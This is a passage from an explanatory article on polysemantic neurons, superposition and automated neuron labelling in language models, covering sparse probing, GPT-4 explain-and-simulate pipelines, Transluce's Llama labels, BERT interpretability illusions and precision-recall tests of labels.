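Each concept has a capacity of 4/(4 + 8), or a third of a dimension, so the 15 concepts together use five of the six available dimensions. The 9,216 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-2B form about 42 million pairs, with each neuron in 9,215 of them, so a neuron with only five themes would be a mild case. Real codes needn't use pairs or equal weights, and the output directions in a real residual stream probably overlap too, which adds interference that this example leaves out.

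### Evidence from trained language models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked for groups like these in real models. It applied sparse probing to seven models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the text has some property, and a sparse probe may use at most k neurons. With k = 1, it finds the single neuron that best tracks the property. Raising k shows whether a small group does better.

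The more than 100 properties included 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose two words mean something quite different on their own. For each compound, the dataset had 2,000 short passages ending in the compound, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different one, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by a different one. A neuron had to detect the combination to separate the first group from the others, because each word also appeared in one of the other groups.

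Many single neurons did this almost perfectly. But when Gurnee and colleagues ran them on a much wider range of text, the same neurons were active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model, for instance, responded to "prime factors" and to "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant". Its strongest activations would not have revealed this, because 16 of its top 20 examples in a search of 10 billion tokens were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

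Researchers found three neurons in one layer that were all active on the phrase "social security" and mostly inactive when either word appeared with other words. Each neuron was also activated by other phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. This is what we would expect from the six-neuron code, where the group holds the information and each neuron has several unrelated triggers.

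Phrases of this kind suit superposition unusually well because two of them can't end at the same token. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish alternating interference, where one feature is active and the model has to avoid mistaking it for another, from simultaneous interference, where both are active and the model has to recognise both. Simultaneous interference is much harder to handle, but it never arises between two such phrases. In the six-neuron code, this would rule out the volcano error.

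They also show that two dimensions can hold any number of features without error if exactly one is active at a time, always at full strength. The features are evenly spaced around a circle, and a negative constant removes the interference from neighbours. More features require longer vectors and a more negative constant. Five features need a squared length of about 1.4 and a constant of −0.4, while 100 need about 507 and −506. Gurnee and colleagues looked for large input weights combined with large negative constants in the Pythia models, and found them mainly in the first quarter of the layers. They call this only suggestive, because the construction concerns compression in the residual stream and other causes could leave the same pattern.

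Their ablation experiments tested a different kind of neuron, one that seems to represent a single broad property such as "this text is in French". In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, fixing one French neuron at zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% and left other languages nearly unaffected. In the largest, which has about 524,000, removing one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. So some apparently single-feature neurons do affect the model's predictions. This fits the capacity account, in which important features get their own neurons.

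The paper reports no such ablation for the compound-word neurons. In the six-neuron code, removing neuron 1 would leave an active motorcycle concept with only 1 unit, the same as four unrelated concepts, and would affect the brand, cars, toys and carnivals in the same way. Removing a neuron like 111 should therefore damage the model's handling of several unrelated phrases at once. Until someone checks this, the evidence for those neurons is correlational.

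The evidence is also about what activates neurons, while a mixed list of promoted words describes their output. The compound-word neurons are in early layers, where vocabulary projection is least reliable. So Gurnee and colleagues provide good evidence that real models store phrases in shared neurons, but only indirect support for the idea that superposition causes mixed output lists.

### Superposition and polysemanticity

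Researchers often use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably, but superposition is a possible cause of polysemanticity. A researcher can observe polysemanticity by studying a single neuron. Superposition is a property of a whole layer or vector space, and demonstrating it conclusively requires identifying more features than there are dimensions.

If a layer of neurons represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must help represent more than one feature. Superposition in an MLP layer therefore implies that some of its neurons are polysemantic. But superposition can also occur in the residual stream, whose axes have no activation function of their own and are not neurons. Each neuron that takes input from such a stream could still respond to a single feature.

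Superposition can occur even when each feature uses only one neuron. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels, for a total of 200 features. Other parts of the model already represent whether the text is code or romance, and can use that to tell which of a neuron's two features is present.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without any superposition, and for more than one reason.

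### Features that don't line up with neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, motorcycles as (1, 0) and invoices as (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, and someone studying them one at a time would call them polysemantic. But the directions are still perpendicular, so a linear readout can recover both features exactly, without interference.

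*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives a three-dimensional example with the concepts "noun", "singular" and "animal". A network could store them along its three axes or as the vectors (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1). It would behave identically either way, as long as every step is linear and later weights undo the change. On this view, neurons with one meaning need explaining.

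An activation function breaks the equivalence. In the rotated example, invoices give the first neuron −0.71, which a ReLU turns into zero. Rotating the result back gives (0.5, 0.5), half motorcycle and half invoice. Activation functions therefore encourage features to line up with neurons in an MLP, though Solinsky and Pakhomov say they do so only somewhat. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, notes that a network may represent features as combinations of neurons even when its architecture treats the neuron directions differently from other directions.

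Some calculations use combinations of features. To multiply x and y, for example, a network can use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. A neuron that helps compute the first square responds to x + y, so it is active when either quantity is large. It would look polysemantic to anyone who thought of x and y as the features, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the network has enough neurons to represent them separately.

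### Chance at the start of training

Lecomte and colleagues argue that the random weights a network starts with can be enough to produce polysemantic neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises their argument, saying that random initialisation makes a constant fraction of features collide on the same neurons and that regularisation and noise during training also play a part. These polysemantic neurons can appear even when there are more neurons than features. Lecomte and colleagues call this polysemanticity incidental because the network gains nothing from it.

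Features can share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. As a rough illustration, if 15 features are each assigned to one of 30 neurons at random, the chance that all 15 get different neurons is only 1.4%. On average, 3.5 pairs of features share a neuron, although at least half the neurons are unused. Training doesn't assign features at random, and it can separate features that start out together. But for rare features, the pressure to separate them is weak if it comes only from the few texts that contain both.

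A neuron can also seem to respond to several concepts when its inputs share a word form, as *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and texts about money may simply respond to the word. This could inflate input-based measures of polysemanticity, but it can't explain an output list whose words are all different. Such a list might also reflect a broad concept that nobody has named, a possibility that needs separate tests.

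### How to tell the causes apart

The effect of widening the layer should depend on what causes neuron sharing. If the cause is superposition, sharing should fade as the number of neurons approaches the number of features. If it is the lottery, sharing would decline more slowly and persist well beyond that point, with an average of 0.35 colliding pairs even among 300 neurons. If features don't line up with the axes, adding neurons may not reduce sharing at all.

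This works in a toy network, where the experimenter sets the number of features, but it is hard to apply to language models. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger Pythia models represented some properties, including programming languages, with fewer neurons, but that the representation of compound words changed surprisingly little. They suggest that larger models also learn more of the rare features, which would leave neurons in short supply. If so, finding that neurons in a larger model still share features can't refute superposition. Elhage and colleagues' definition of features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron adds to the difficulty, because it assumes that sharing ends once a network is large enough.

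A more practical test compares single neurons with random mixtures of neurons. If the neuron axes were arbitrary, a single neuron should predict a property no better than a random mixture. Gurnee and colleagues ran this test on compound words in the early layers of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the best individual neurons clearly outperformed the best random mixtures. This counts against rotation as the whole explanation, at least for those layers. It doesn't distinguish superposition from chance, since colliding features would also line up with neurons.

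One could distinguish these two explanations by looking at which features share a neuron. In the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, features that tended to occur together got perpendicular directions where possible, while features that never occurred together got opposite ones. If superposition causes mixed lists, the concepts in a list should therefore occur together less often than randomly chosen concepts of similar frequency, a difference that collisions at initialisation should not produce. For the illustrative neuron, superposition could plausibly pair the brand with carnivals, but cars and motorcycles often appear in the same text, so a shared meaning explains their pairing better than superposition does.

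Retraining the model from different random weights would be informative only if the same groupings recurred across runs, which would be evidence against pure chance. Groupings that changed from run to run would be consistent with chance, but also with the six-neuron code, which would work just as well with its concepts distributed differently among the pairs.

False positives are the most direct sign of superposition. If someone knew which neurons represent motorcycles and which represent toys, they could activate both groups and see whether the model also promotes words for volcanoes. If the features were only rotated relative to the neurons, this third concept would not appear, because the features' directions don't overlap.

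## How one-concept labels are written, and why they look right

Language models now write most neuron labels, which are short explanations, in ordinary language, of what a neuron responds to or promotes, such as "words about motorcycles". A person can write one in a few minutes, but GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, so researchers at OpenAI automated the work in 2023. Their pipeline produces one label per neuron, even if the neuron has more than one meaning.

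### Explaining, simulating and scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 both to write the labels and to score them. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the set-up. The pipeline runs GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and records every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, it gives GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens paired with their activations. GPT-4 then writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.

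The next step tests the description. A second copy of GPT-4, called the simulator, receives the label and some excerpts that the first copy did not see. At each token it estimates the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The label's score is the correlation between these estimates s_t and the real activations a_t:

r = Σ_t (a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √(Σ_t (a_t − ā)² × Σ_t (s_t − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. In an invented example, a neuron's activations on the five words of "She rode her motorcycle home" are 0, 2, 0, 8 and 0. From the label "motorcycles", a simulator might estimate 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, which gives a score of 0.97. From the label "riding", it might put the 10 on "rode" instead, which gives a score of exactly zero. Halving all the estimates would change neither score, because correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, regardless of their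 size.

The vast majority of the labels for GPT-2 XL scored poorly on this test, as OpenAI's announcement of the paper acknowledges, and the average score was 0.151. The announcement reports that over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one per cent, had labels scoring at least 0.8, but that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Even a score of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation in activation unexplained, since the explained share is the square of the correlation. A separate audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found high error rates even among the most confident labels.

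Some low scores occur because the neuron has no simple description, and others because the method failed. OpenAI raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and having it revise the label after seeing the neuron's activations on them, but people still wrote better labels than GPT-4. Lee and colleagues changed the format of the evidence, replacing the token-by-token list with the plain excerpt followed by the tokens on which the neuron was most active. This raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 when the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, but made no significant difference when GPT-4 wrote them.

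### Labels for every neuron in Llama

In October 2024 the research lab Transluce released labels for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) explains how the labels were made. Neurons in this model can have negative activations, so each has two labels, one for its most positive examples and one for its most negative. The two can be related. For example, one neuron is strongly negative on text about Portland and Puget Sound, and strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast".

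The pipeline makes several changes to OpenAI's. The text comes from a large collection of chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web pages. The explainer, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o mini, receives 10 to 20 excerpts with the strongly activating tokens marked. It writes 25 candidate labels, a small fine-tuned simulator scores them, and the pipeline keeps the best.

Neuron 8883 in layer 31 shows why it helps to write several candidate labels. The excerpts included a notice to shareholders, a software bug report, a Russian sentence about data and an Italian one about black holes. One label, describing terms related to technical information or official documentation, sounds reasonable but scored 0.01. Another listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. All four excerpts contain "ab" or its Cyrillic counterpart.

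Choi and colleagues compared their automated labels with a human expert's on 100 random neurons. The automated labels averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55, and the automated label scored higher for 75 of the neurons. Their simulator was trained on similar automated labels, which could have favoured them, so they repeated the comparison with one that wasn't. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automated labels and 0.34 for the expert's. This is good evidence that the explainer summarises excerpts about as well as a careful person. But the expert worked from the same top-activating excerpts, so the comparison doesn't test whether those excerpts represent the neuron well.

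Later work has kept much of this design. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues the parts of open models, still offers OpenAI's method under the name *oai_token-act-pair*, with newer models writing the labels. Other researchers have changed the explainer's input or the number of concepts it may report. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), for example, groups a neuron's activating texts before describing them.

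Labels can look better to people than their scores suggest. Five members of Lee's team viewed each neuron's activations on OpenAI's website and rated its labels from 1 to 5, using only neurons whose original labels had scored above 0.35. The labels GPT-4 wrote from OpenAI's original format averaged 4.37. On a larger sample of neurons chosen the same way, labels of this kind had an average simulation score of only 0.23. The simulator was GPT-3.5, and a stronger one would probably have narrowed the gap. But a label can also fit everything a rater sees and still predict the neuron's activations badly, because of how the pipeline selects what to show.

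### When one theme fills the top examples

Suppose the illustrative neuron is active on texts about all five of its themes, but slightly more active on the brand. In an invented corpus of 60,000 excerpts, each theme accounts for 600. Activations on each theme follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 5 for the brand and 4 for each of the other themes. The brand makes up only a fifth of the 3,000 relevant excerpts, but it would account for about eight of the ten excerpts with the highest activations, because the upper tail of a bell curve thins out so fast. If the other themes averaged 3, the brand would account for practically all ten.

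An explainer given those ten excerpts will label the neuron with the brand's name. That label would correctly summarize them, and more excerpts from the top of the ranking would only seem to confirm it.

Scoring on new text does little to correct the error, because the pipeline selects most of that text in the same way. Choi and colleagues, following Bills and colleagues, scored each label on the 20 highest-activating excerpts from a separate part of the corpus and five random ones. The random excerpts lower the scores of labels that are too broad, but rarely of labels that are too narrow. In the invented corpus, 4% of excerpts concern motorcycles, cars, toys or carnivals, so five random excerpts would include none of these about 82% of the time. The simulator would predict high activations on the brand and low ones elsewhere, and would usually be right.

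Gurnee and colleagues found that neuron 111 responded to "prime factors", although most of its top examples were fragments of German words. Someone labeling the neuron from those examples would probably have mentioned only German.

Choi and colleagues found that the neurons with the most influence on a particular response sometimes had activations well below the range that their labels describe. They also found neurons with Bible-related labels that were active on text with no biblical content. They suggest superposition as one possible explanation. If so, a label based on a neuron's strongest activations could describe those correctly but not the weaker activation that influenced a given response.

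Showing excerpts from the whole activation range to the explainer would help with a neuron like the illustrative one, but it could also make a neuron with one clear role look polysemantic. Weak activations are much more common than strong ones, and some of them may be interference that doesn't affect later layers.

### One neuron on three datasets

A label also depends on which texts were searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) discovered this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* while looking for meaningful neurons in BERT, a Google model that turns a whole sentence into vectors instead of predicting the next token. Their "neurons" are the 768 entries of a vector in the final layer, not MLP units. BERT computes this vector at a marker before the sentence, and researchers commonly use it to represent the whole sentence.

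The sentences that most activated neuron 221 showed a different pattern in each of three datasets. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, several of the top examples were about the meaning of a song, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples opened with a date and described events, such as talks about a new stadium for Everton football club and a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the top examples from 198,085 sentences in novels, characters pulled out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had only one of these datasets would have found a consistent pattern and labeled the neuron with confidence.

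To find out how common this was, the researchers added a fourth dataset, a broader sample of Wikipedia, and judged sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the sentences with the highest values on a neuron, the sentences with the highest values along a random direction (a random mixture of all 768 entries), or random sentences. Two people looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were random. A pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

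| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Patterns were far more common in a neuron's top sentences than in random sentences, so they were not just imagined. But the top sentences of a random direction, which nobody would expect to stand for a concept, were at least as likely to have a pattern. A clear theme among a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron stands for a concept. The themes also changed with the data, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

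Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that each dataset covers only a small part of language. Quora questions, encyclopedia sentences and lines from novels occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, and a simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its vector. The sentences furthest along a given direction will therefore differ between datasets.

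Pooling the datasets wouldn't necessarily solve this. For a given neuron and pair of datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time. When they didn't overlap, the combined top ten would all come from one dataset, so the other dataset's pattern would be missing.

The second cause, which explains why there are patterns at all, is that BERT places similar sentences close together. If one sentence about songs lies far out in some direction, its neighbours probably do too, so the top ten can share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among each set's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two overlapped more when people had found a pattern (a score of 0.026, against 0.010 when they had not). Both scores are low on a scale that runs to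 1, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't show that it accounts for most of the patterns.

Unusual sentences alone don't seem to explain the illusion, which persisted when the researchers removed the 1% of sentences furthest from the others, and also when they removed the furthest 10%. Such sentences could have produced a similar effect because they filled many of the places in the neurons' top tens. The most distant 1% of Quora questions took 48% of the places, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 of the top tens.

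The third cause is the people doing the judging. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set on average and another found 1.6.

Some neurons in BERT do track something general, but their top ten sentences are a poor guide to what it is. The researchers sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. In any one dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. About 2% of pairs showed a consistent trend in all four datasets, which is also far more than expected by chance.

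The finding about random directions may not apply to MLP neurons. BERT's sentence vector resembles the residual stream, where no axis is special, while Gurnee and colleagues found that the best individual MLP neurons tracked compound words better than random mixtures did. The dependence on data is harder to avoid. Bills and colleagues drew their excerpts from GPT-2's own training data, and Choi and colleagues combined chats with web pages, so both used a wider range of text than a set of Quora questions. But both scored their labels on text from the same source they had used to write them. If neuron 221 had a label about song meanings, new Quora questions would support it just as well as the old ones.

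### What activates a neuron and what it promotes

A label may correctly describe every text that activates a neuron and still be wrong about the neuron's effect. OpenAI lists this as one of the limits of its method and gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Such a neuron might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences, and the texts that activate it most strongly would look the same in either case.

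*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares labels based on inputs with labels based on outputs, for neurons and for features from sparse autoencoders. One feature is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Neither description is adequate alone, but together they suggest a feature that promotes "war" in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

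Their input-based method, MaxAct, gives an explainer the top-activating examples, as in the pipelines above. They propose two output-based methods:

- VocabProj gives the explainer the 50 tokens at the top and the 50 at the bottom of the feature's vocabulary projection.
- TokenChange runs 32 random passages through the model, fixes the feature at a high activation, and gives the explainer the tokens whose logits change most on average.

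TokenChange costs more than a single matrix multiplication, but it includes the effect of later layers, which vocabulary projection leaves out.

The researchers tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label, and five that should not. The label passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

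For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MaxAct labels passed the input test 85.6% of the time and Transluce's labels 89.8%. VocabProj, which uses no text, reached 71.2%, and TokenChange reached 74%. A label with no information should pass about half the time, which makes these figures less impressive. Incomplete labels can also pass. If the illustrative neuron's label named only the brand, five sentences about the brand would still easily score higher than five neutral ones.

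The order reversed on the output test. For features in Gemma-2's residual stream, the judge matched MaxAct labels to the right texts 49% of the time, compared with 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. Output labels did better across all models and feature types, but even the best methods reached only about 45 to 50% on MLP features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP feature changes the residual stream only gradually, so amplifying one changes the text less visibly. They also describe the output test as fairly noisy. Combining all three methods generally gave the best results on both tests, although the Transluce labels stayed slightly ahead on inputs.

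The researchers also compared MaxAct and VocabProj labels by hand for 100 sparse autoencoder features, but no neurons. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. All these labels had passed both tests, so the share of unrelated pairs might well be higher in an unfiltered sample.

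Output labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature but are missing from a dataset. Some sparse autoencoder features appear "dead", meaning that no text in the dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 such features from their output labels and promoted tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. Many of the successful prompts were just the start-of-text marker followed by one promoted token, which is unlike ordinary text.

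For the illustrative neuron, an input label and an output label could both be accurate and have nothing in common. If its top examples all concern the brand, the input label will name the brand, while the output label must cover motorcycles, cars, toys and carnivals as well. VocabProj alone doesn't solve this, because it passes the whole mixed list to an explainer, which again has to write one description.

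### Asking for one explanation

An explainer model that has to name a pattern will usually name one. Neuronpedia publishes its explainers' output, and one run of its *np_acts-logits-general* method includes the explainer's reasoning as well as its label. The explainer was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and the unit came from a network related to sparse autoencoders. The tokens that activated the unit most included "Lookout", "alan", "something", "locked", "time" and "DIAG". According to the explainer's restatement of its instructions, it had to give a pattern in 3 to 20 words and avoid listing tokens. None of the instructions it restated allowed it to answer that there was no pattern.

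In the working, the labeller considers a word followed by its completion, then a declaration of some state, then an entity followed by a specification. The labeller rejects one of these as too abstract, then proposes others much like it. Nearly any two neighbouring words would fit "key word plus expected continuation". The list of tokens would have been more informative, but the instructions didn't allow it.

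Another explainer on Neuronpedia is instructed that not all the top examples have to match the pattern, "but a majority should". This is sensible when the exceptions are noise. But if six of the illustrative neuron's ten examples concern the brand and four concern toys and carnivals, an explainer following this rule would leave out the evidence of polysemanticity.

When no single theme fits, a label can also become so broad that it fits almost any text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature with the input label "Mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events, particularly in various contexts", which would fit most sentences in a newspaper. This label passed both their tests, and so did an output label for the same feature that covers self-reflection, purpose and themes in literature or philosophy. Bills and colleagues had also noticed that their own explanations were too broad.

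The label also depends on the explainer. For one entry in GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia shows two labels made with the same method. GPT-4 Turbo described it as responding to words for personal names or locations, while GPT-5 listed mentions of a specific basketball player and sequences of repeated numerals. The second label is narrower and covers two unrelated patterns, so a stronger explainer may sometimes report a mixture even when the format favours a single theme. For another entry, people had written labels such as "assigning blame" and "partial attribution", while GPT-4 Turbo's label described a connection or relationship between ideas. Neither entry has scores for its labels, so it's unclear whether the more specific ones are more accurate.

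An explainer might label the illustrative neuron "consumer products and leisure activities". Every word on the list fits, so a reader would probably accept the label. But the label also implies that the neuron promotes "bicycle", "sofa" and "holiday", which the list gives no reason to expect.

### The case for imperfect labels

The main argument for automated labels is that neurons would usually go unlabelled without them. The expert in the Transluce comparison needed about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that speed, labelling one side of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would take about 27,500 hours, or 13 years of full-time work. The automated labels cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

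One-concept labels also make a large model searchable. Transluce built an interface in which users can look for neurons by meaning, group them and change their activations. Choi and colleagues report that users found previously unknown spurious correlations behind some of the model's known failures. In a search like this, a wrong label does little harm if the user checks the neuron before relying on it. Even the misleading "Bible" labels were useful once someone noticed that the neurons were active on unrelated text, because the mismatch pointed to a possible source of error.

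A label is at least useful as a hypothesis to test. To test "This neuron responds to the brand", one could try texts about the brand, about its competitors and about subjects unrelated to electronics. OpenAI's revision step, which asks for counterexamples and then looks at the activations, is a simple version of this test.

The defence is weaker for neurons that a search fails to return. A user looking for neurons related to carnivals won't find the illustrative neuron if its label names only the brand, and so has no reason to check it. Changing a neuron's activation is riskier still. Choi and colleagues found that such editing needs labels that are also accurate about related contexts where the neuron plays no part. Suppressing the illustrative neuron to stop a model from mentioning the brand would also lower the logits of words for motorcycles, cars, toys and carnivals, which a user couldn't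 predict from the label.

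## How to test whether a label is true

A label is a prediction about when the neuron fires, meaning when its activation exceeds some chosen threshold. The prediction fails when the neuron fires on a passage that the label leaves out or doesn't fire on one that the label covers.

Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the label covers. Precision is the share of the passages matching the label on which the neuron fires. If F passages make the neuron fire, M passages match the label, and B passages do both, then

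recall = B / F

precision = B / M

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2B / (F + M)

F1 combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1. The score stays close to the lower of the two, so perfect recall can't make up for very poor precision. Some papers swap the names "precision" and "recall" because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, rather than the label as a predictor of the neuron.

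### Three labels for one neuron

Suppose the example neuron fires strongly on 100 of 10,000 passages, and 40 of those 100 are about the brand. These counts are invented.

| Label | Matching passages | Matching passages with a firing | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The brand" | 50 | 40 | 80% | 40% | 0.53 |
| "Leisure and consumer goods" | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 100% | 0.10 |
| "The brand, motorcycles, cars, toys or carnivals" | 200 | 100 | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |

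A pipeline working from top-activating examples would probably produce the label "the brand". This label misses 60 of the 100 firings, but anyone who checked it only by writing passages about the brand would be satisfied, since the neuron fires on four out of five of them. "Leisure and consumer goods" covers every firing but wrongly predicts 1,900 more, on sofas, holidays and the like. The five-item list also covers every firing, with only 100 false predictions. It could still be more precise. For example, the neuron might fire on motorcycle reviews but not on motorcycle accidents, in which case the label could specify reviews.

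The ranking depends on the threshold. If a higher threshold left only the 40 strongest firings, and 36 of them were about the brand, F1 would be 0.80 for "the brand" and 0.33 for the list, so the one-concept label would be better. Neither threshold is correct in itself, but a high one can hide part of what a neuron does, because weaker activations can affect the model's output, as Choi and colleagues found with their "Bible" neurons.

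### One broad concept or several?

Precision and recall also help test whether a neuron that seems mixed represents one abstract concept that the observer has no word for. English uses "uncle" for both a father's brother and a mother's brother, while some languages have a separate word for each. A speaker of one of those languages might think an "uncle" neuron mixes two concepts.

A neuron for a broad concept should fire on members of the category that aren't on the list, as in the test for sleekness in the cat-and-car neuron. In the invented counts, 200 of the 2,000 passages on leisure and consumer goods concern the five listed themes, and the neuron fires on half of those 200. If it fired on the whole category at that rate, it would also fire on about 900 of the other 1,800. It fires on none, so the broad label is false, however well it fits the list of words.

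The test works best with unlisted members of the category that aren't much like any of the five themes, such as sofas, board games and beach holidays. Scooters and circuses are poor choices because a neuron with separate features for motorcycles and carnivals would probably respond to them too.

A defender of the single-concept view could propose a narrower label, such as "things that excite small boys", which excludes sofas. This is legitimate, but the new label then has to predict that the neuron also fires on dinosaurs and football stickers. A label fitted to the five themes after the fact has no advantage over the list until it predicts a sixth theme.

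Nobody can write test passages for a concept that has no name, but recall still limits what such a concept could be. The five-item list covers all 100 firings, so any unnamed concept would need to have instances in these five themes and nowhere else in 10,000 passages.

Vague wording can make a broad label hard to test this way. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* points out that many of the labels GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL name a general concept and then a special case, such as geographical locations, "particularly related to Shanghai". It isn't clear whether this label predicts firing on Paris. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", which is equally vague. For the illustrative neuron, the label "leisure and consumer goods, specifically the brand" has a precision of 80% on one reading and 5% on the other, so the tester has to choose a reading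 first.

These counts are invented, so they don't show how often real neurons are mixtures. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* claims that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models has found polysemantic ones. It also reports that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons. This second point is a weaker answer to the objection than it looks, because an explanation might score badly if GPT-4 failed to find the abstract concept, or if the neuron has no meaningful pattern at all, a possibility the post raises.

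### The error rates of confident labels

Estimating a label's precision requires passages chosen because they match the label, while estimating its recall requires passages chosen because the neuron fires on them. A test that uses only one of these sets can't detect the errors that the other would reveal.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the precision and recall of GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that, by their count, had a simulation score of at least 0.8. For precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each into a sentence. They checked these sentences by hand and found over 95% valid. For recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the label. They counted the neuron as firing whenever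 its activation was above zero.

Average precision was 0.64, average recall was 0.50, and mean F1 was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels do carry information. But these were the labels GPT-4 was most confident in. On average, predictions based on them missed half the firings, and more than a third of the predicted firings did not happen.

Many of the errors resemble the failure of "leisure and consumer goods", in that the label names a whole category and the neuron responds to only part of it. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. One labelled "color-related words" fired on a sentence with "violet" and "pink" but not on one with "magenta". Another, labelled as responding to the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists,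 fired on Einstein but not on Stephen Hawking.

The zero threshold lowers recall, because it counts even the faintest activation as a firing that the label should have predicted. It can't explain the poor precision, since a higher threshold would have counted fewer firings on matching text and made precision worse.

The audit also explains how a label with a nearly perfect simulation score can be half wrong. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test uses five top-activating excerpts, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the random five does is about 0.5%, so the test almost never checks the false half of the label. Within the sample of 300, the simulation score did not usefully predict F1 (the correlation was −0.1), but all these labels had high scores, which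 makes a correlation hard to detect.

The researchers then tested whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour as the labels suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, then replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers ran such tests on tasks involving numbers, verbs and locations, changing groups of neurons at once because they expected information in MLP layers to be spread over many neurons.

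Groups of neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels did about as well as random groups on most tasks, and somewhat better on numbers. Groups chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words did much better than either. So some neurons did have a strong combined effect, but choosing by label mostly missed them. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough. But their measure counts only whether the model gives the expected answer, so it can miss partial effects like that of the "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large.

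### Which scores to trust

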